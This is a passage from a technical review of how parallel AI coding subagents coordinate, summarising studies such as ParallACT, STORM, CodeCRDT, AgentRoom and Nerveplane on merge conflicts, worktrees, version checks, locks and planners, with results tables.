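| Parallel, synchronizing | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% (1.52) | 64% (1.30) |
| Parallel, messaging, told both tasks | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) | 48% (1.59) | 71% (1.24) |

Opus 4.8 attempted only 85 of the 155 pairs, and the remaining 70 were harder, so its results in the table can't be compared directly with those of the open-weight models. Its percentages are based on 50 contradictory or 35 complementary pairs, so small differences are unreliable, but the drop from one agent to two unaware agents is clear for both kinds of task.

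Telling Opus 4.8 agents about their partner made no reliable difference. Letting agents exchange messages helped the open-weight models a little but used more tokens. Among the messaging setups, Opus 4.8 did best when the agents synchronized and each had its own inbox instead of sharing one message file. This raised its success rate to 32% on contradictory pairs and 77% on complementary ones, but on contradictory pairs it used 2.23 times as many tokens as one agent. Having the agents take turns worked better on contradictory pairs and used about as many tokens as having them work in parallel, unaware of each other.

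In another version of the experiment, Mediratta and colleagues let each agent run its own task's tests while working. On contradictory pairs, each of the two Opus 4.8 agents passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the combined program passed only 38% of the time. One agent given both tasks and both sets of tests succeeded 98% of the time, so the failures were not due to a lack of programming ability. An orchestrator can't assume that two subagents' work is compatible just because both report that their tests passed.

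### How the parallel runs failed

Mediratta and colleagues examined every failed run of Opus 4.8, both as a single agent and as parallel agents. Single agents nearly always failed because of an ordinary programming error, such as putting code in the wrong function. When parallel agents worked on contradictory tasks, 58% of failures involved two halves that passed on their own but not in any combination. Almost all of these had a merge conflict.

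Failures on complementary tasks tended to be less obvious. Of the failures, 53% were semantic conflicts, in which the changes merged without a conflict but the two halves used mismatched names, function inputs or data formats. For example, one half might return a list when the other expects a dictionary.

Better merging recovered some of the contradictory pairs. With unaware open-weight agents, success rose from 9% with Git alone to 19% when a language model with about half a billion parameters resolved the conflicts. The published results already count a pair as a success if any of the three merging methods works. Because the model that resolved conflicts was so small, ParallACT doesn't show how well a capable orchestrator could combine the same work. The lead in the GPT-5.5 experiment, which had written half the code itself and could run the tests, resolved most of its conflicts.

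The messages failed mainly because of timing. Unlike in CooperBench, agents had to run a command to read their messages, and they usually did so only when they started and finished work. They never read about a third of the messages and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Faster delivery alone may not be enough, since CooperBench delivered messages automatically and the messages still didn't raise success.

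The content of the agents' discussions was better than in CooperBench. Agents discussed the right piece of code in 88% of contradictory runs and reached a specific agreement in 59%, but 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function but used different variable names or quotation marks, which is enough to make Git report a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the other to combine the code.

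Deciding who would edit the shared code helped. When the researchers told both agents about both tasks, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them in 85% of the contradictory conversations, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to fewer than a fifth. Runs in which the agents assigned an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs in which they did not. Some of this gap may arise because easier tasks are also easier to divide. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the work was no longer parallel.

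### Taking turns and edit history

Taking turns avoids merge conflicts, but the second agent can still delete the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted a handoff as an overwrite if the second agent deleted at least half the lines that the first had just added. Overwrites happened in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. After an overwrite, the first agent's task passed its tests 37% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise.

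When agents could see the edit history, the share of handoffs with an overwrite was 30%, compared with 15% when they could not. The researchers had expected agents to be more careful if they could see who had made earlier changes and why. In runs where each agent had two turns, the agents also restored their own deleted code more often with the history (39% of runs) than without it (15%).

The transcripts suggest an explanation. An agent that saw another agent's edits in the history often compared them with its own task and concluded that they were a failed attempt at it. Without the history, the same code looked like part of the existing program, and the agent was more likely to build on it. The history also let the agent restore an old version with a single Git command.

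The history had a smaller effect on the final result. For Opus 4.8, success on contradictory tasks was 54% without the history and 50% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The average for open-weight models fell from 60% to 53%. Giving each agent a second turn didn't reliably help either, although Opus 4.8 then used 1.88 times as many tokens as one agent on contradictory tasks and 1.49 times as many on complementary ones.

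These agents knew that somebody else had worked on the code but were not told what the earlier agent's task had been. An orchestrator could tell the second subagent what the first was asked to do and which behaviour to preserve. That might prevent the misunderstanding, but ParallACT didn't test it.

### An orchestrator that had seen both tasks

In the arrangement most like ordinary subagents, one agent received both tasks and was told to assign each to a separate subagent. This orchestrator could read the code and decide what instructions to give, but it could not edit files. With Opus 4.8, it succeeded on 29 of 50 contradictory pairs and 27 of 35 complementary pairs. A single agent doing all the work succeeded on 31 contradictory pairs and 30 complementary pairs. These differences are too small to show whether delegation lowered the success rate, but delegation cost more, especially on contradictory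 pairs.

With the open-weight models, all six combinations succeeded less often with an orchestrator than with one agent on both kinds of task, by an average of 13 to 14 percentage points. On contradictory tasks, the orchestrator still did much better than any parallel pair that had not been told both tasks. On complementary tasks, however, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 66% for two agents that exchanged messages. An orchestrator that knows about both tasks may fail to pass on a detail that the subagents need.

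The high scores with Opus 4.8 also don't prove that its subagents worked well in parallel. The instructions let the orchestrator run them in parallel or one at a time, and Mediratta and colleagues don't report which it did. If it usually ran them one at a time, the setup closely resembled a handoff between two agents, which had nearly the same success rates (54% and 77%, versus the orchestrator's 58% and 77%).

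The two parallel agents that knew both tasks are better evidence of how much this knowledge helps, because they definitely worked at the same time, in separate copies of the code. Opus 4.8 still reached 56% and 83%, so knowing both tasks can prevent most of the failures without making one agent wait. But on contradictory tasks, those agents used 2.74 times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 1.58 times for the orchestrator. An orchestrator may avoid some of that negotiation by assigning the shared code to one subagent at the start.

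The token counts for the open-weight models are harder to interpret. In five of the six combinations, the orchestrator and its subagents appeared to use fewer tokens than a single agent on contradictory tasks, in one case only 26% as many. That would be surprising, because two subagents normally have to read some of the same code. The software may not have counted all of the subagents' tokens.

The experiment also required the orchestrator to use exactly two subagents and give each of them one of the tasks, even though the researchers had selected those tasks because they conflict. This removed one of an orchestrator's most useful choices. Without this rule, it could have given both changes to `isidentifier` to the same subagent. It would first have had to notice the overlap, which ParallACT made easier by presenting both requirements side by side.

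Mediratta and colleagues argue that taking turns is impractical in a large organisation, because an agent might have to wait for 99 others. This is less of a problem for an orchestrator, which can run overlapping tasks one after another and the rest in parallel. If only two of ten subagents had tasks that change the same function, nine could start immediately.

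## Experiments comparing separate copies with a shared workspace

CooperBench and ParallACT mostly tested agents working without a joint plan. An orchestrator that plans its subagents' work must also decide whether to give them separate copies of the code, such as Git worktrees, or one shared folder. With separate copies, conflicts stay hidden until somebody merges them. In a shared folder, each subagent can see the others' changes immediately and adapt to them, but it can also overwrite them or find, partway through its own task, that the program is broken.

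Worktrees are the usual way to give subagents separate copies. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls them the cornerstone of parallel work by agents. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code blocks a subagent that has its own worktree from editing the main copy. However, a command that a user permanently approves in one worktree is usually approved in all of them.

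*Glite ARF* (2026) describes up to twelve agent sessions running in separate worktrees on one computer, with no merge conflict reaching the main version. Each session had its own research task, so there may have been few conflicts to begin with.

### The best case for worktrees

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested worktrees with an orchestrator and subagents, which it calls a manager and engineers, on two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite consists of 16 Python libraries with the function bodies removed. Agents fill them in, and the score is the percentage of tests that pass in each library, averaged across libraries. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce research papers, and a language model grades their code.

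Their system works as follows:

1. The orchestrator works out which parts of the program depend on which others. It assigns a part only after everything that part depends on is finished and merged.
2. It divides the available work among the subagents and keeps closely connected files together. Each subagent gets a worktree based on the latest main version and a list of the files and functions to write. Certain shared files are off limits.
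3. The subagent runs the relevant tests, fixes any failures and commits its work.
4. The orchestrator merges the commit. If Git reports a conflict, the subagent that made the commit fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were:

| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Subagents in one folder, told to avoid each other's files | 56.1 | 55.5 |
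| Subagents in worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 |

On PaperBench, subagents given only instructions scored slightly lower than a single agent, while subagents using worktrees scored six points higher than the single agent. Geng and Neubig point out that PaperBench tasks start with no files to divide among subagents, so the orchestrator has to work out how to split the task from the paper being replicated. Worktrees may therefore help most when task boundaries are vague.

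The three-point gap between worktrees and instructions on Commit0-Lite is weaker evidence. Two runs of the worktree system on one library, minitorch, scored 8.7% and 34.3%, a difference that moves the average by 1.6 points. In the lower-scoring run, the orchestrator never assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests need.

On Commit0-Lite, the worktree team took 1,583 seconds per library, compared with 693 for one agent, and cost about four times as much. It also used 313 steps on average, compared with 85. Geng and Neubig raised the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 and saw little improvement. But on PaperBench the single agent had used only 67 of its 100 steps on average, so it often stopped before reaching the limit, and raising the limit couldn't help in those runs.

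The Commit0-Lite score rose when the maximum number of subagents was raised from two to four, but fell when the maximum was raised to eight. On the library simpy, four subagents working in separate files scored 92.1%. With eight, the orchestrator assigned several of them different functions in the same file, `events.py`, and the score fell to 44.3%.

### How STORM rejects outdated edits

In May 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* that the merge is too late to discover a conflict, because by then each subagent has built more work on its own assumptions. Their system, STORM, puts all the subagents in one folder and checks every save with a form of optimistic concurrency control. The orchestrator still assigns each subagent its own files, but a subagent can read the others' files and sometimes has to edit them.

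Each file has a version number, which starts at 1 and rises by one with every accepted save. STORM records which version of each file a subagent has read. If *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of files that subagent *i* has read, a save by that subagent is valid only if

*v*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>obs</sup> = *v*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>cur</sup> for every file *g* in *S*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *v*<sup>obs</sup> is the version it read and *v*<sup>cur</sup> is the current one.

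If the check fails, STORM leaves the file unchanged and sends the subagent a message with the file's current text, any changes to it since the subagent last read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that subagent, so that two subagents don't keep making each other's edits outdated. The subagent then redoes one edit, which wastes less work than repeating its whole task.

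In the online shop, both `pricing.py` and `checkout.py` are at version 1 when the three subagents read them:

| Time | Attempted save | Versions the subagent has read | Current versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Coupon subagent, `pricing.py` | pricing 1 | pricing 1 | Accepted; `pricing.py` becomes version 2 |
| 10:03 | Member subagent, `pricing.py` | pricing 1 | pricing 2 | Rejected; the message contains the coupon function |
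| 10:04 | Member subagent again, keeping the coupon function and renaming `get_price` | pricing 2 | pricing 2 | Accepted; `pricing.py` becomes version 3 |
| 10:05 | Bulk subagent, `checkout.py` | pricing 1, checkout 1 | pricing 3, checkout 1 | Rejected; `pricing.py` is out of date |
| 10:07 | Bulk subagent again, now calling `unit_price` | pricing 3, checkout 1 | pricing 3, checkout 1 | Accepted; `checkout.py` becomes version 2 |

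No other subagent had edited `checkout.py` by 10:05, so a check of that file alone would have accepted a call to a function that no longer existed. The strict rule also rejects harmless edits. STORM would have rejected the bulk subagent's save even if the only change to `pricing.py` had been a spelling correction. Two subagents that edit unrelated functions in the same file also block each other, so a file that every subagent needs can become a bottleneck.

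Version numbers don't prevent the duplicate rounding helpers, because the bulk subagent never read `coupons.py`, and they don't show that one subagent counts in cents and another in dollars. For such problems, STORM relies on *intent comments*. Each subagent must put a one-line comment above any code it adds or changes, giving the subagent's name and the code's purpose. Other subagents must keep the comment and the code unless their own task requires a change. A comment such as `# member: discount in whole cents` could prevent the five-hundred-dollar discount, but only if the member subagent includes the unit.

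STORM checks only saves made with its own editing tool. If a subagent changes a file with a shell command or a script, STORM can detect the change afterwards but can't stop it.

### STORM's results

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with Geng and Neubig's worktree system on Commit0-Lite, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four subagents. The first score is the average pass rate per library. The second pools the tests from all 16 libraries, so a few large libraries dominate it. The costs and times are totals for all 16, calculated from the published efficiency figures:

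| Arrangement | Mean pass rate | Share of all tests passed | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% | $66 | 6.5 |
| One folder, instructions alone | 65.4% | 24.0% | $185 | 11.6 |
| Worktrees | 63.8% | 24.6% | $212 | 8.6 |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% | $292 | 12.9 |

STORM scored higher than worktrees on 11 libraries, the same on four and lower on one, so its lead does not depend on one lucky run. It scored higher than the single agent on seven libraries, the same on eight and much lower on one, chardet (22.1% compared with 99.7%).

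Comparing STORM with a single agent is less fair than comparing it with worktrees, because the single agent was limited to 100 steps while a team could use up to 690 (50 for the orchestrator and 80 for each of two tasks per subagent). STORM also took twice as long as the single agent and cost more than four times as much. The three team arrangements had the same limits, although STORM cost the most.

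With the other two models, a single agent had a higher mean pass rate than STORM. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the single agent scored 75.3%, STORM 70.5% and worktrees 57.4%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scores were 65.2%, 63.2% and 44.0%, in the same order. With every model, STORM still passed a larger share of all tests than the single agent, mainly because it did better on very large libraries. On PaperBench, STORM beat the single agent by 3.6 to 7.3 points and worktrees by 1.4 to 10.7 points.

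Some of these differences depend on very few runs. With Qwen, the single agent's lead comes entirely from the library jinja, where it scored 98.8% and STORM scored zero. That STORM run's published cost and running time are identical to the worktree run's, which may be a copying error. With DeepSeek, two worktree runs ended after spending only 30 cents each, and a third has no recorded cost or time. Without the three libraries from those runs, STORM's lead over worktrees shrinks from 19 points to four.

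When Liu and colleagues ran STORM with Sonnet 4.6 but without the intent comments, the mean pass rate fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and the share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%. Without the comments, STORM was 5.5 points better than instructions alone and 7.1 points better than worktrees. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the one-line comments, which subagents could also write without version numbers. Liu and colleagues did not test the comments in the other arrangements. In ParallACT, agents that could see who had changed the code were more likely to delete it, so the stated purpose and the instruction to preserve the code may matter more than the author's name.

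### More subagents and overlapping tasks

Liu and colleagues then varied the maximum number of subagents, again with Sonnet 4.6 on Commit0-Lite. The orchestrator could use fewer, and on simple libraries it used only two:

| Maximum subagents | Average used | Mean pass rate | Share of all tests passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 71% | 38% | $199 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 83% | 46% | $292 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 87% | 70% | $429 |

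STORM did not show the decline at eight subagents that Geng and Neubig had found with worktrees, although Geng and Neubig used an older model. The total time stayed at about 13 hours, so the extra subagents got more done without finishing sooner. Each extra subagent also had its own step allowance, which could explain part of the gain. Going from four to eight subagents cost another $137 and raised the mean pass rate by only four points. The share of all tests passed rose much more because the gains came mainly from babel and jinja, which have thousands of tests.

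Subagents' tasks often depended on each other or overlapped, even when they were narrow. With a maximum of four subagents, 91.4% of tasks named a single file, but half showed signs of depending on other tasks, and 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another task's files. With a maximum of eight, the overlap rate rose to 35.1%. One reason for the overlap is that the orchestrator's instructions allowed it to split a large file by function. Among the runs with up to eight subagents, the orchestrator tended to reject more work in its reviews in runs with more overlap.

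These figures come from task descriptions and reviews. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the version check itself rejected a save, so the amount of work subagents had to redo is unknown. The check also left many problems unsolved. In nearly all the failed runs, subagents edited files outside their tasks, and STORM accepted edits to the same file from more than one task.

The one conflict that the paper traces in detail is stronger evidence for the value of better planning than for the value of version numbers. On jinja, the orchestrator using worktrees discovered while merging that other work depended on `utils.py`, and a subagent had to redo its task. STORM's orchestrator had put `utils.py` and the closely related `async_utils.py` in one task and scheduled the work that used them accordingly. An orchestrator using worktrees could have made the same plan.

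### Workspaces that merge edits automatically

Another approach is to accept both edits and combine them. A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) stores shared data so that several people or programs can edit it at once without locks, and all copies end up identical. Some collaborative text editors use CRDTs. They give each inserted character a unique identifier and record its position relative to its neighbours, so edits can reach different copies in different orders and still produce the same text. If two edits insert text in the same place, a fixed rule based on the identifiers determines their order.

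Suppose the shop's code contains the line `total = base`, and an order comes to 10,000 cents. The member subagent adds ` - 500` to the end of the line to take five dollars off. At the same time, the bulk subagent adds ` * 0.9` to take ten percent off. The CRDT keeps both additions. If it puts the bulk discount first, the line becomes `total = base * 0.9 - 500`, and the customer pays $85. If it puts the member discount first, the line becomes `total = base - 500 * 0.9`. Multiplication is done before subtraction, so the customer pays $95.50, more than with either discount alone.

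The order depends on the identifiers, which are unrelated to prices. With worktrees, Git would report a merge conflict on this line, and STORM would reject the second save. The CRDT produces a semantic conflict instead, because its guarantee covers only the text, not how the code behaves.

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) used a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) to let up to five agents write one program together. One agent first writes an outline with a marker for each missing part. To claim a part, an agent writes its name beside it in a shared list, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the list again. If two agents claim the same part, the CRDT keeps only one name, and the other agent looks for different work.

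Pugachev gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six small web programming tasks and ran each one 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence:

| Task | Change in time when parallel | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | +39.4% | +189% |

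Parallel work slowed down three tasks and sped up the other three. Pugachev classed the parts of the three slower tasks as closely connected, but did so after the experiment, from reading the generated code. The parallel agents also wrote much longer programs on the slower tasks, and Pugachev notes that they wrote more characters per second on five of the six tasks. But users don't benefit from length itself, and some of the extra code could be duplicated work, which the experiment did not measure.

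The CRDT lost no edits, but semantic conflicts remained, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched data types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5–10% had such conflicts, but the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent, since the overall rate would have to be at least 20%, so the true rate is unclear. Both sets of runs used the CRDT, so the experiment did not test whether it works better than worktrees.

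### Claiming files in a merging workspace

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, August 2026) added file claims to a workspace that merges edits with a CRDT. The agents have equal rank and no orchestrator. An agent can claim a file, message the others and see which agent holds each file. The software rejects a claim to a file that another agent holds, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to a file it hasn't claimed.

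Cho and Lee calculate how often agents would collide without claims. If *N* agents each choose one of *K* files at random, the probability that at least two choose the same file is

1 − ∏<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*N*−1</sup> (1 − *k*/*K*).

If each agent independently picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% for two agents, 52% for three and 81% for four. Copies of the same model probably collide more often.

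The main test was to write a financial ledger with Sonnet 4.6 in ten minutes. A model graded the code from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later also ran the programs and checked ten basic functions, such as creating an account:

| Arrangement | Average grade | Functions that worked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies combined at the end | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents, merging workspace only | 0.575 | 4.91 |
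| Two agents, merging workspace and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Two agents, full AgentRoom with claims and messages | 0.669 | 5.06 |

When both agents wrote a file with the same name, the software kept the later one, so one agent's `server.ts` replaced the other's. The poor result for separate copies is not evidence against worktrees, because Git would have reported a conflict.

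The table also gives little evidence that claiming files helps. The full system clearly led in the grades, but when the programs ran, it was barely ahead of the merging workspace alone (5.06 functions compared with 4.91). In an analysis of the logs, runs in which agents wrote to unclaimed files had a higher average grade (0.67) than runs in which they claimed every file (0.58). Cho and Lee suggest that an unclaimed edit is often what lets a stuck team make progress.

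The clearest result is that pairs were less likely to give up than single agents. Across four tasks and three models, 31% of single agents abandoned the job, typically after writing one small file, compared with 5% of pairs. Having a second agent may be enough to explain most of this difference, because if two agents each gave up 31% of the time independently, both would give up only about 10% of the time.

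Adding more agents lowered the ledger's average grade from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. In one four-agent run, two agents claimed `types.ts` and `transactions.ts` within two seconds of each other, and then both withdrew their claims. One of them claimed the files again but still hadn't written `transactions.ts` almost five minutes later, so another agent wrote it.

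### Subagents in an ordinary shared folder

Codex's own subagents share the orchestrator's folder. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested them in November 2026 on jobs that involve building a whole program or library. The orchestrator could decide whether to delegate and how to divide the work. On randomly chosen jobs, across three generations of OpenAI's models, delegation raised the share of tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

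STORM's 16-point lead over a single agent with Sonnet 4.6 is much larger. The step limit on STORM's single agent might explain part of the difference, since Lyu and colleagues let their single agent work until it declared the job finished, for up to four hours. They did not test version checks, comments or worktrees, so we can't tell from their results how much these protections would have helped.

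Subagents sometimes produced useful work sooner than a single agent. On the benchmark NL2Repo, which tests the parts of a library separately, the team using GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for a single agent. On ProgramBench, which tests complete programs, the team had no early lead because no test could pass without the file that connects the parts, and the orchestrator wrote that file later than a single agent did.

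In longer runs on a few difficult programs, Lyu and colleagues told the orchestrator to use subagents aggressively and never let two of them write the same file. Two of the 30 team runs ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs. In another case, the orchestrator wrote the core of a Lua interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. A merge or a version check would not have detected the problem, because no two edits conflicted.

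Other failures came from edits to code that the whole program used. While rebuilding a compiler for the language Solidity, the orchestrator added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which broke every program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests but missed the error because they all used one-line programs. No subagent was writing code at the time, so STORM would have accepted the edit as long as the orchestrator had read the current files.

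## Simulations of locks, shared task records and advance scheduling

Tests with language models are expensive, and their results depend on the model as well as on the locks or instructions being tested. A simulation avoids both problems by replacing the agents with simple programs and changing only the coordination method. It shows what a lock or a shared record can achieve when every agent uses it as intended, but not whether language models will use it that way.

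### Why repetition grows with the number of agents

Suppose *N* agents each pick one of *K* tasks at random, without seeing each other's choices. Each agent passes over a given task with probability 1 − 1/*K*, so all of them pass over it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*N*</sup>. On average, the number of different tasks the team completes is

*D* = *K* · [1 − (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*N*</sup>],

and the share of its work that repeats other work is 1 − *D*/*N*. With 32 agents and 32 tasks, (31/32)<sup>32</sup> is about 0.36. The team completes about 20 different tasks, leaves 12 undone and spends 36% of its effort on repeats. With fewer agents and the same 32 tasks, the waste is much smaller:

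| Agents | Different tasks completed | Share of work repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 8 | 7.2 | 10% |
| 16 | 12.7 | 20% |
| 32 | 20.4 | 36% |

Repeats accumulate if the agents keep choosing tasks at random and nobody removes finished ones from the list. After a second round of 32 picks, the team has done 64 pieces of work but only about 28 different tasks, so 57% of its work is repetition. After a third round, the share rises to 68%.

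The calculation applies to agents that choose their own work. An orchestrator can avoid the problem by giving each task to only one subagent, but subagents with vague instructions still choose their own searches and helper functions.

### Locks with and without a record of finished tasks

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulates teams of up to 32 agents, which are scripted programs, not language models. It tests grite, a coordination tool Sarkar built that stores a task list and a log of every claim, change and completion inside a Git repository. The tasks are abstract entries with no code to write, which lets Sarkar control how often agents try to claim the same one.

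Each agent repeatedly picks a task and works on it. Without coordination, it picks freely. With locks, it must claim the task first and back off if another agent holds it. In the third arrangement, it also consults a shared record and skips tasks that a teammate has finished. With 32 agents, the averages were:

| Arrangement | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks completed per round |
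|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A conflicting edit here means one agent overwrote another's entry in the task list, such as a task's status, so the figures don't measure how often agents would damage each other's code.

Locks alone left most of the repetition in place because a lock only keeps two agents from doing a task at the same time. In the online shop, the coupon subagent might lock the task "write a rounding helper" at 10:00, finish at 10:04 and release the lock. At 10:05 the bulk subagent can then take the free lock and write a second helper. With a record of finished tasks, it would see that the helper was already written and move on. The subagent should check the record after it gets the lock, because if it checks earlier, the previous holder may finish the task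 between the check and the claim.

Dividing the number of different tasks per round in the table by the share of completions that were new gives a total of roughly 10.6 completions per round without coordination, 10.7 with locks and 8 with locks and a record. The team with a record finished less work overall, but all of it was new.

Sarkar concludes that locks and shared state are both necessary, but the study did not test a shared task record without locks, so the benefit of adding locks to a record is unknown. With only a record, agents could still pick the same task at the same moment, but they would not redo tasks from earlier rounds.

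A second set of results seems to contradict the first. There were 104 conflicting edits without coordination, 192 with locks only and 12 with locks and a record. In the same order, the agents redid finished tasks 36, 180 and 0 times. These counts come from a separate run in which Sarkar deliberately made many agents compete for the same tasks, so they shouldn't match the earlier ones. However, locks alone now produced more conflicts than no coordination, reversing the earlier result. Sarkar explains why locks fail to prevent repetition, but not why they would make it worse. Since the counts are totals and not shares, the team with only locks may have completed more tasks.

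Updates to the shared record can also be lost. Sarkar describes two agents that each add a different label to the same task. If the record is an ordinary file and the last save overwrites the earlier one, one label disappears. The tool keeps both labels by using a CRDT, the kind of merging data store that CodeCRDT used for code. Merging suits a task list better than a program, because two labels rarely contradict each other.

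An agent can ignore grite's locks, although the scripted agents never did. Sarkar has not yet tested the tool with language models or with agents that ignore the locks.

### Language models with a task list and locks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest live counterpart to these simulations. Teams of up to five agents wrote 20 small Python functions, each in its own file. In every round, each agent saw a list with the status and owner of every task, and a lock blocked edits to any file another agent held. In one version, a program assigned all the tasks beforehand and gave each chain of dependent tasks to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed tasks themselves.

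Teams with assigned tasks had a median of 4 test failures during their work, compared with 19 for self-organised teams, which claimed their own tasks. The median team with assigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, and the median self-organised team 0.88 times as fast. The comparison probably makes self-organised teams look better than they were, because the researchers had to repeat runs 91 times after timeouts, always for these teams.

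Agents that claimed their own tasks overwrote files that teammates had written in earlier rounds, even though the list showed who owned what. They also overwrote each other's files within a round, despite the lock. All the agents in a round decided at the same time, so none could see a teammate's new claim before choosing. A file lock also doesn't prevent a second agent from overwriting the file just after the first releases the lock.

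In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first task in the first round. At least five tasks were open at that point, so agents choosing at random would all have picked the same one in at most 1 in 25 runs. The task was to format numbers, and one agent planned to round them to two decimals while another planned to use three. This is a single run that the researchers chose as an example, but it closely resembles the mismatched rounding helpers in the online shop.

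Claims sometimes reach another agent in time. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes a team of four agents designing an optical device. Two of them had begun tuning the same widths and positions, but one saw the other's claim in the shared record early enough to change direction. By contrast, in the CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues traced, an agent duplicated a claimed task because it had not reread the notes.

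Agents with tasks assigned in advance waited slightly longer for slow teammates. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up any unfinished task. The assignments also came from a program that already had information on every dependency, which an orchestrator usually has to work out.

### A planner that schedules the work

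If agents choose badly, a planner can schedule their work before they start. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) argues for this approach because agents edit so fast that they have often written conflicting code before a warning about a teammate's change arrives. Muku built a planner into Nerveplane, a coordination tool, and tested it on the NP-Bench benchmark.

For each task *w*, the planner receives a scope *σ*(*w*), the set of files the task will write, and a set *c*(*w*) of the shared interfaces or data formats it relies on. It then works as follows:

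1. It records that task *j* depends on task *i* if *i* writes something that *j* relies on, that is, if *σ*(*i*) ∩ *c*(*j*) ≠ ∅.
2. It makes the first task on the list that writes a file the file's owner. Any other task that writes the same file gets changed instructions, and so does any task that depends on another.
3. It sets a merge order in which producers come before consumers. If tasks depend on each other in a circle, it ignores one of the dependencies.
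4. It goes through the tasks in that order and puts each one into the first batch where no other task writes the same file. Tasks in a batch can run at the same time.

The online shop's three tasks would produce this plan if the member discount came first on the list:

| Task | Writes | Relies on | Merge order | Batch | Change to its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member discount | `pricing.py` | Nothing new | 1 | 1 | None |
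| Coupon codes | `pricing.py` | Nothing new | 2 | 2 | Stay out of the owner's file |
| Bulk discount | `checkout.py` | `pricing.py` | 3 | 1 | Use the new function name and unit |

The member and bulk tasks are in the same batch because they write different files, even though they fail the UT Austin test for independent tasks. If the bulk subagent has already written a call to `get_price`, the combined program fails regardless of which copy Git merges first. The plan works only if the bulk subagent starts from code that includes the merged member task, or learns the new name and unit beforehand.

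Muku first ran nine scenarios with scripted agents and merged their work with Git. In a version with warnings, the system alerted an agent when it noticed that a teammate had changed a relevant file:

| Arrangement | Scenarios integrated cleanly | Merge conflicts | Lines to rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1 of 9 | 13 | 54 |
| Warnings | 4 of 9 | 12 | 49 |
| Planner | 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

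Without coordination, agents succeeded only in a scenario with unrelated tasks. Warnings also worked when one task followed another, because the second agent had not yet made its edit. When agents edited at the same time, the warnings came too late to have any effect. When *n* agents rewrote one file, there were *n* − 1 conflicts with or without warnings, and none with the planner.

The simulation's rules made most of these results inevitable. A scripted agent made the compatible edit whenever the planner had changed its instructions or a warning had arrived in time, and otherwise it made the conflicting one. The planner always acted before the work started and the agents always obeyed, so the perfect score confirms that the planner's logic is sound but is little evidence of how language models would behave.

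NP-Bench also doesn't measure how long the plan takes. Eight tasks that must write the same file would need eight batches, so running them in parallel would gain nothing unless the planner could move some of the work to other files. Subramanian and colleagues replayed real projects and found that scheduling caused delays even with perfect foresight.

### From dollars to cents

Muku's main live test resembles the shop's mix-up over units. One agent replaces an invoice field called `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, a whole number of cents. Another agent, in its own worktree, writes code that adds up invoices. The agents edit different files, so Git merges their work without complaint, but the result is broken unless the second agent uses the new field. The table shows how many merged programs worked:

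| Model | Runs per arrangement | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
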